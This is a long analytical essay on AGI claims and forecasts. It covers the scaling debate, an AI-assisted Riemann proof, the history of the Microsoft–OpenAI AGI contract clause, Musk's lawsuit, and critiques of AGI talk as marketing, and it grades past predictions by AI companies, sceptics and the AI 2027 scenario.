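The hybrid also used nearly two orders of magnitude less energy. Marcus concludes that models of the language-model type don't learn a solution that carries over to a bigger puzzle. But some of the drop occurs simply because the bigger puzzle takes more moves. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* blocks, or 7 moves for three and 15 for four. A system that finishes 7 moves 34 per cent of the time gets each move right about 86 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. At that rate it would finish 15 moves only about 10 per cent of the time, even if its solution carried over perfectly, and a short series of attempts could easily include no successes. The hybrid's lead is still large, but a symbolic planner is ideal for a puzzle with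 fixed rules and a definite goal, so the experiment shows less about work without written rules.

Other prominent researchers have shared Marcus's doubts about scaling language models. LeCun said before leaving Meta that human-level AI wouldn't come "just by scaling LLMs". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own laboratory, calling 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and saying the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". Richard Sutton, known for arguing that general methods with more computing power beat hand-built knowledge, has praised Marcus for exposing the limits of language models. R&D World calls Sutton's praise a reversal, but it is compatible with his earlier argument if learning from human text is itself a way of building in human knowledge.

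In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Academics knew the methods well but had seen fewer unreleased models than people at the companies. They also had less to gain from optimism.

### What the results of 2026 changed

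When Transformer surveyed the alternatives, it found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Then, on 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Terence Tao had said in March that solving it would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

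A new proof of a problem that had gone unsolved for more than 160 years can't have been copied from the training data. It badly weakens the strongest form of Marcus's case, that such models can't reason reliably far beyond their examples. It also makes Brockman's bet look better than it did in the spring, because Claude also belongs to the language-model branch.

The weaker claim, that scaling alone isn't enough, has not been refuted. "Scaling" can mean making the same model bigger or using more computing power in any way that helps. The models of 2026 also relied on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and outside tools. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, so conventional software with explicit rules could check every step. A defender of hybrids could say this looks rather like a neural network working with a symbolic system, and a defender of language models could answer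 that Claude found the argument and Lean only checked it.

The effect on the AAAI survey is harder to judge. None of the 2026 results has produced a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so they can't have proved the 76 per cent wrong. But those researchers answered before AI had settled any famous open problem, and some would presumably answer differently now. One insider, Legg, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent amid the November results, according to Inc. Russia.

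Wang went much further, arguing that the proof shows AI has passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He thinks models that still do badly at ordinary jobs lack know-how and context, not raw intelligence. This assumes that difficulty forms a single scale with mathematics at the top, and that everything below it comes easily to a system that can do mathematics. Understanding AI describes the alternative, in which AI solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

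After Elon Musk greeted the proof as superintelligence, LeCun replied that AI still can't drive a car everywhere without human help, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of recordings. With that many recordings, it is hard to blame the failure on a shortage of context. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes two good replies from other users. One said that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people, and the other said that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training.

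The second reply explains only part of the gap. A billion hours is 50 million times as long as 20 hours. Counting the driver's whole life, which is about 100,000 waking hours over 17 years, reduces the ratio to about 10,000. Whether that matters again depends on how AGI is defined. A system that needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person would fail ARC Prize's definition, which requires AGI to learn as efficiently as a person, but OpenAI's charter sets no limit on how much training a system may use.

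## Contracts, investors and the argument that the claims are marketing

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft therefore had billions of dollars at stake in questions such as whether AGI must learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. The history of the contract shows what the term was worth to two companies that knew the technology well. It also bears on the common objection that AI companies say what they do about AGI because it is profitable.

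### The AGI clause

The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI limited that access, announcing that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the limit through seven years of company notices.

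OpenAI later said that its nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would determine when the company had "attained AGI", using roughly the charter's definition. An AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms, according to VentureBeat. This exclusion was originally meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use, The Decoder reports, citing the Financial Times.

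By 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had put more than $13 billion into the company, and the safety clause had become a source of leverage. OpenAI could end or change Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) writes that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler called the board's power to declare AGI a huge conflict of interest. While the two companies were negotiating new terms, Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* suggested that OpenAI might use that power.

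OpenAI did not declare AGI, and Windows Central noted that Altman was even conceding that existing technology wasn't built for it. This counts against the view that a company will claim AGI whenever doing so would be profitable. But a dubious declaration would probably have led to a court fight with the partner that supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI may also have had less freedom to declare AGI than outsiders assumed.

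### A test measured in profits

In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft had made the year before. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to a more familiar test, that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

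Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* (2024) assumed that the $100 billion meant annual profits and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit. The wording that Willison quotes from The Information is easier to satisfy. It refers to total profits, so a company making $10 billion a year in profit would reach the threshold in ten years, though it would never meet an annual one. It also refers to the ability to generate the profits. OpenAI might have argued that a system had that ability long before the money came in, and Microsoft would presumably have disagreed.

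Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence even when the figures are undisputed. Google has earned far more than $100 billion from search advertising, but nobody considers its advertising system generally intelligent. If three companies built AGI in the same month and started a price war, their customers would get most of the benefit, and none of the three might ever make $100 billion. If The Decoder is right that the profit condition was added to a test of ability, the advertising system would fail the ability test, but all three AGIs could still fail the profit condition.

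The condition makes more sense as a commercial term, because it lets the early investors collect their full return before OpenAI can withhold its best technology. Thurrott judged that it favoured Microsoft. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the clause already gave OpenAI much less power to withhold technology.

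### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, the day Altman told a livestream audience that AGI had become a hugely overloaded term, OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft in which major terms still depended on AGI. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".

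Microsoft would, however, keep its licence to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring that it had achieved AGI, though a verified declaration would still have saved OpenAI money. The public notice set no final year for the revenue share or the exclusive rights, but according to Microsoft's *Earnings Call Transcript* from the next day, both continue "until AGI or through 2030".

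Siegler thought a panel was better than the old arrangement, but asked who was on it and how its members could define AGI when nobody else could. The companies answered neither question in their notices. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, it also issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. They did not publish the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would assess intelligence or profits.

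### What the April 2026 amendment left

The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI would go on paying it the same share of revenue until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the payments could not exceed a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider.

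| Terms | Who or what decided that AGI had arrived | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreement | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover the AGI system |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | Possibly little before 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | Payments, exclusivity and access to research methods would end |
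| April 2026 | Not stated | Nothing for payments or exclusivity; not stated for research methods |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, also read it that way. They are clearly right about payments and exclusivity.

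The April notice does not mention the panel, the contractual definition or Microsoft's access to research methods, so their status is uncertain. If the October terms still apply wherever the companies did not replace them, the panel's only possible remaining role is to decide whether Microsoft loses that access before the end of 2030. Otherwise, the panel has no role. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes how the company governs itself, no longer has a rule about who decides when the company has attained AGI. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* reports that Microsoft told its investors it had royalty-free use of a frontier model until 2032 and planned to exploit it fully.

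Outsiders can't tell from the amendment when either company expects AGI, because they don't know what each of its terms was worth to the companies. If a panel verified AGI by the end of 2028, OpenAI would lose two years of savings by having agreed to pay through 2030. If the payments were $10 billion a year and OpenAI gave verification by then an even chance, that concession would cost it $10 billion on average. But OpenAI also got a cap on the total and the freedom to sell through any cloud, and Microsoft gave up an exclusivity that AGI would have ended anyway.

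The amendment affects how much weight to put on Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" five months later. In late 2025, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have required the panel's judgement and put Microsoft's income at stake. By September 2026, the payments no longer depended on AGI. Brockman was giving a personal opinion, which might not have triggered anything under the earlier terms either, but OpenAI had much less reason to be careful with the word than a year before.

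### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, asked a court to decide that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it. In his first complaint, in February 2024, he cited as evidence *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Microsoft's own researchers had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of an AGI system.

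The researchers had also called that early version incomplete, but the complaint's argument depended on GPT-4 being a finished version that met the charter's definition. Morris and colleagues, writing in the same year, rated ChatGPT only as Emerging.

No court settled the matter. Musk dropped that suit and filed another in federal court, and by the time it went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Musk said Altman and Brockman had misused $38 million he had given to support a charitable research lab. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that she dismissed the claims for breach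 of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely".

Musk said he would appeal because the jury "never actually ruled on the merits", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). He is right that the jury didn't rule on the merits, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept to its mission or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### What investors are paying for

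The verdict removed an obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. Three weeks later, on 8 June 2026, the company announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The same day Altman published a plan with three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts* reports both announcements and notes that OpenAI was losing more money than it made. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its latest funding round, and Anthropic, which had filed a week earlier, at $965 billion. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* predicted that both companies would seek more than $1 trillion.

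Investors who pay such prices for a company without profits are paying for what it might become. Suppose a company would be worth $200 billion as an ordinary software business and $5 trillion if it built AGI first. A price of $852 billion then implies that investors put the chance of AGI at about 14 per cent, and each additional percentage point adds $48 billion. The $200 billion and $5 trillion figures are invented, but if the real ones are anything like them, a company can gain a lot by choosing the more exciting of two true statements about its work.

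A stock market listing may discourage the worst exaggerations. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has pointed out that a public company has people checking its balance sheet and a regulator watching it. Investors can also sue over false statements of fact, but American courts generally treat vague optimism as puffery, which no reasonable investor would rely on. A lawyer could test OpenAI's figures for how often its agents finish tasks unaided, but would struggle to prove that an "AGI era" had not begun.

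### The argument and its academic forms

The suspicion that talk of AGI is marketing can be set out as an argument:

1. AI companies gain when people believe AGI is near.
2. The term is loose enough for a company to claim it has met it, or nearly met it, whenever it likes.
3. Outsiders can't check.
4. So the companies' statements carry no information about how near AGI is.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender come closest to making the full argument that AGI claims are marketing. *The Myth of AGI* (2025) calls AGI "a vague signifier" that helps technology executives raise billions while avoiding accountability. Hanna and Bender write that its definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever is supposedly building it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted he had no pithy definition, and OpenAI and Microsoft settled on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Hanna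 and Bender worry most about what the promise of AGI displaces. They cite the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who said AI's emissions needn't trouble us because AGI would solve climate change, and they link such promises to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States.

*The Myth of AGI* is a short polemic with examples that suit its case. They do show that powerful people use AGI to dismiss present problems. But Schmidt's remark is not evidence about whether AGI is near, because it would be a bad reason to ignore emissions even if AGI were due next year. The $100 billion test measures the wrong thing, but it is an odd example of vagueness, since Hanna and Bender themselves describe it as much better defined than the rest.

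In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a theory of how the promise of AGI lasts. Ordinary hype about a new product fades once buyers find out whether it works. "Deep hype" concerns the transformation of civilization at some undefined date, so almost nothing that happens now can disprove it. The paper contrasts AGI with insulin, which had one definite use. A narrow technology like that has trouble recovering from failure, but promoters of a technology with no fixed use can always make another promise. Belsunces Gonçalves bases the theory on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI, sorted by the uncertainties they exploit. Four of these uncertainties concern the technology itself, including what AGI means and when it will come, and five concern its effects, such as who will govern it and whether it endangers humanity.

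The theory fits a promise of universal abundance very well, but it fits the automated researcher badly because that is planned for a specific month, March 2028. It fits Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have AGI by the end of 2026 even worse. The paper also assumes that AGI lacks "technical feasibility". This premise is disputed, and much of the argument depends on it, because if a far-off promise turns out to be achievable, it was only made early.

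Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, uses a much smaller body of material and reads it more closely. It consists of two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long. Barkett's method is critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording, emphasis and omissions build a picture of the world. Both essays turn out to make the same four moves:

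- The writer declines to be a prophet and then prophesies.
- AGI appears as the next step in history, or as a moral necessity.
- The writer admits real risks inside a story that stays optimistic.
- The writer's company is central to the future but never appears as a business with something to sell.

Competitors have good reason to sound different. Since these two don't, Barkett argues, the pattern must come at least partly from the position their companies occupy, though imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. The evidence is only two essays, with no comparison group. If a retired professor who expected AGI soon and sold nothing wrote the same way, the pattern would come from the belief and have little to do with running an AI company.

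Barkett accepts that the essays reassure investors and manage regulators, as an economist might say, but argues that they also help create the role of authorized steward of humanity's future, which their writers then appear simply to occupy. If the essays were only public relations, disclosure rules might be enough to deal with them. Barkett asks how people outside the companies could contest the writers' authority, and sets aside whether the forecasts are accurate.

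*Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors, criticizes researchers. It draws on earlier scholarship about AI and its goals and presents no new experiment. The paper identifies six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they share an aim. Another is "generality debt", the habit of using a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The paper recommends that the field pursue several specific goals at once. A reader could accept all of this and still expect AGI next year, because the criticism concerns whether AGI is a good goal rather than how soon it could be reached.

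Of the four works, only Hanna and Bender's gives much direct support to the conclusion that we can learn nothing from the statements. The other three explain why companies talk about AGI and how that talk affects everyone else, and their criticisms would matter just as much if the companies turned out to be right.

### Motive and looseness

The first premise is true, but a motive to say something doesn't make it false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and it says so both about drugs that work and about drugs that don't, which is a reason to want a trial. The company's claim would carry no information only if the company were just as likely to make it when it was false.

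AI companies don't always behave like that. OpenAI did not declare AGI when it could have gained from doing so. In its November report on research agents, it disclosed that the agents still did badly at some kinds of work and had contributed few of the main ideas behind its new models. A company that said only what made AGI look close would have left these facts out. A cynic could answer that small admissions make the large claims more believable, as Barkett's third move implies. That may be why OpenAI published them, but they are informative either way.

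The companies' interests also differ more than the marketing argument assumes. Under the October 2025 contract, the arrival of AGI would have saved OpenAI money and lost Microsoft money. An announcement that both companies accepted would therefore have been much stronger evidence of AGI than one from OpenAI alone. The April amendment removed most of this useful conflict between their interests.

The second premise is true of the phrase "AGI era" but not of some other statements. The published description of OpenAI's research intern set a low standard, but OpenAI couldn't have claimed that a chatbot met it. Outsiders can judge OpenAI by its charter's definition whether or not its leaders mention it. Astra's result on the Remote Labor Index is evidence against what the company's president has said.

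A defender of the premise would point to the 2028 target, which OpenAI has since made easier to hit. Written definitions don't help much if the company can replace them. But OpenAI had published the earlier version, so readers could see the change. The contractual definition of AGI is a worse case, because billions of dollars depended on it and nobody outside the companies would know if they had altered it between 2023 and 2026.

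### Can outsiders check?

When Hanna and Bender wrote in mid-2025, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. That changed in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organizations that would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

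METR's study of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of such access. A journalist with only the staff's estimates of their own productivity would have greatly exaggerated the pace of progress, but METR could correct those estimates with the company's internal benchmark scores. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to AGI.

Outsiders can check some claims without special access. Anyone with enough computing power can have a machine check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, regardless of how much Anthropic stood to gain from it.

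None of this checks whether a company has reached AGI. The evaluators inside the laboratories study risks and the pace of research. The panel in Microsoft's contract would have had to decide whether AGI had been reached, but the companies never announced its members, and it may no longer have anything to decide. The third premise is therefore out of date for claims about what models can do and how fast research is moving, but still largely right for claims of AGI.

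### Calls to slow down

Companies also say things that look bad for business. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that a law for frontier laboratories include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

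Time horizons are doubling about every 110 days, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days on its own could fall half a doubling or more behind its rivals with each major model. Few investors would welcome that from a company about to sell them shares, so waiting would be a strange choice if talk of AGI were only a way to raise money.

But Amodei proposed a law, which would make rivals wait too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that rules presented as restraining an industry can end up serving its leading firms. If compliance cost $100 million a year, for example, a laboratory with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a newcomer with $200 million would spend half. Compulsory waiting could also help the top companies keep their positions.

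Sacks's objection is a good one against the idea that Amodei's proposal must be sincere because it would be costly, but it is weaker as an account of the whole plan. The power to block risky training would probably first affect whoever had the most capable model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. Most start-ups don't train frontier models, so the rules would not affect them. The newcomers with most to fear are the few with enough money to try. Sacks has interests too, as a venture capitalist and a member of the political camp that has resisted AI regulation, but having interests doesn't make either him or Amodei wrong.

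OpenAI's version of the idea would hurt its business less. *OpenAIが上場準備へ「すべての人にAGIを」* ("OpenAI prepares to list: 'AGI for everyone'") (Raymond, 2026) reports that in its June plan, published on the day it announced its stock market filing, OpenAI foresaw an international body to coordinate frontier AI and allowed for joint action to slow development if necessary. This would scare off few shareholders, because the slowdown is only a possibility, has no set date and would happen only alongside competitors.

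Some critics go further than Sacks and count the warnings themselves as advertising, since a product that governments must restrain sounds very powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves lists existential danger among the uncertainties that feed deep hype, and Hanna and Bender advise equal suspicion of the "promise or threat of AGI". Some warnings may well work as advertising. But if promising AGI and warning about it both count as hype, then nothing a company could say would count against the theory, and these critics find the same fault in the promise of AGI.

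A company's unilateral actions are better evidence of its sincerity than proposals that would bind every company. OpenAI began its two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 with no assurance that anyone else would stop, but the pause is stronger evidence that it feared its current models than that it expected AGI. Anthropic could provide clearer evidence by adopting the 60-to-90-day wait before any law required it.

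Even proof that Amodei believes his claims would not show that they are true. De Freitas was presumably sincere when he wrote in 2022, after Gato's release, that the game was over.

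## How past claims turned out and how much they should change a forecast

A sincere forecaster can still be wrong, so it helps to check how companies' earlier predictions turned out. Several predictions from 2025 have now reached their target dates. The table also includes one from this month for contrast.

| Made | Prediction | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman: in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Critics and forecasters | True in a weak sense |
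| March 2025 | Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Safety researchers, journalists, later Anthropic | Missed, then true at Anthropic about a year late |
| March 2025 | Amodei: in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it | Nobody | Not checkable |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: a research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI | Met, by its own definition |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: AI "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 | Outside mathematicians | True, and too cautious |
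| November 2025 | OpenAI: "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | Outside mathematicians | True more than a year early |
| December 2026 | Altman: by the end of 2027, what we expect AI to do will have "totally changed" | Nobody | Not checkable |

The table can't give a fair success rate because it lists predictions that people remembered, often because they were bold. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes forecasts that are meant to be gradable. It has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits (slightly under half), 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

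### Code written by AI

Amodei made his prediction on 10 March 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether the prediction came true depends on both.

About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to many teams. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. The share was probably closer to 90 per cent if one-off scripts were included.

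The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's production code by June 2026. Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90 per cent when scripts and experiments were included. The company's stock market filing gives more than 90 per cent of code contributions for September, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) ("Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September") points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution. If it means merged code, the 90 per cent prediction came true at Anthropic after 15 to 18 months instead of three to six.

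The claim was still false for the rest of the industry. In January, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at 20 to 40 per cent in most other businesses. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* gives later figures from the companies, including 20 to 30 per cent at Microsoft, 60 per cent at Airbnb and 75 per cent at Google, though the companies don't all count the same thing.

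Redwood also worked out how much the miss should lower trust in Amodei's forecasts. It guessed that he would have given his prediction about a 65 per cent chance of coming true within six months, and so a miss 35 per cent. A sceptic who had put 80 per cent on a miss would have given 2.3 times as much probability to what happened, which is a modest reason to trust the sceptic more next time. Redwood was more worried that Amodei had called the prediction true when it wasn't.

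Amodei's follow-up about "essentially all" code can't be wrong, because he said only that it might happen. Redwood notes that people often repeat it as something he expected. He made a better forecast in the same talk, with a date range and a probability, but it has had less attention. He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and able to do any remote work, in two to four years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence. Nobody can grade that forecast until at least March 2027.

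### Agents at work

In his sentence about agents, Altman also said that they may "materially change the output of companies", as quoted in Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025). One agent that made a real difference at two companies would be enough to satisfy that wording, and because he said "may", the claim would not be false even if no agent did.

A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the prediction as a failure in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* He had a good case about agents that do office chores, such as the one OpenAI launched in July 2025, because few people adopted them. But programmers did adopt agents. By September 2025, Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

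Altman's recollection fits the weak reading. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman said this month that people were using models for some coding at the start of 2026, but building whole applications with them was not yet mainstream.

The strong reading came true in 2026 in at least one company. Anthropic values its internal use of Claude at customer prices. In April 2026, that value passed the company's monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic makes Claude, so this doesn't show that agents had changed an ordinary firm as much.

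### Discoveries

OpenAI made its two forecasts about discoveries in November 2025. The month before, senior staff, including head of science Kevin Weil, had claimed that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematical problems. Mathematicians quickly pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old papers, and the staff deleted their posts, as The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* recounts. In January 2026 Weil still thought models weren't ready to make a groundbreaking discovery.

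On May 20, according to its *Milestone*, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he thought possible. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. In it, Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that if a person had submitted the result, he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation, according to Antena 3's *Inteligenţa Artificială a companiei OpenAI a rezolvat problema distanței unitare în plan* ("OpenAI's artificial intelligence solved the planar unit distance problem").

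An early version of Astra solved ten more open problems in August. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all the solutions would cost about $2,000 at its prices for Sol. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. The forecast of "very small discoveries" for 2026 was therefore much too modest, and the discoveries that OpenAI had tentatively forecast for 2028 arrived at least 15 months early.

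If the marketing argument were right, we would expect OpenAI to err by claiming too much. Here it claimed too little, perhaps partly because of its embarrassment the previous month, but a company that always exaggerated would not have made this mistake.

### Sceptics by the same rules

Sceptical predictions also vary in whether they can be checked. Redwood's writer expected Amodei to miss his deadline, and was right. The deadline for the forum post's prediction of slower growth in METR's time horizons is the end of 2027.

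In October 2025, Marcus said the trend behind scaling had faded, but he didn't name a measure or a date. Since then the doubling time of AI time horizons has shortened from about seven months to under four. His defenders can answer that he meant gains from bigger models alone, and that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. Amodei's defenders also narrow his claim when they reply that he meant only Anthropic's code. Both forecasters left out a detail that would have settled the matter, so neither should get full credit.

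Sceptics have been most wrong about mathematics. The best score on the top tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. That rise and the Erdős, Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs refute the claims that language models could only recombine known solutions and that research mathematics would stay out of their reach for years. Terence Tao was more careful, warning in January 2026 that many Erdős problems had never had systematic attention, so solving an old one might not mean much. He was right about the AI solutions known at the time, but his doubt does not apply to the later result on the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades and whose best human upper bound dated from 1984.

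Other sceptical claims still stand because the results don't test them. The doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey had no deadline, and neither does LeCun's prediction about language models. In HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* ("The AI expert who made a grim prediction"), Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, argued that AI needed many more practical skills for a messy world and that inertia would delay its effects on society. The best agent completes 41 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so his first point still has support, though less than it had a year ago.

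Marcus's bet with Brundage is the best sceptical prediction of the group, because its terms are definite enough for him to lose it.

A survey of 421 people allows a fairer comparison, because optimists and doubters answered the same questions. Around the start of 2025 they forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI published the results:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
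|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

Half of those surveyed expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of the half who expected it later, so the results give almost no reason to prefer either side's date. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for general intelligence. The survey also included few real sceptics, since 90 per cent expected such machines by 2040.

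### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is the best-known forecast to take the companies' ambitions at face value. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic now describes much the same loop to investors, with each Claude model helping to build the next. In the scenario, the plan works, and OpenBrain goes from automating all of its coding to superintelligence during 2027. Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in an interview. Marcus called it a work of fiction, but that criticism applies to every scenario and can't be scored against outcomes.

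In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explained that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. They knew that each added detail made the whole story less likely, but they thought the detail was worth it because nobody can check a vague story.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts and concluded in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A note in July raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

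| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18bn | About $20bn |
| A leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

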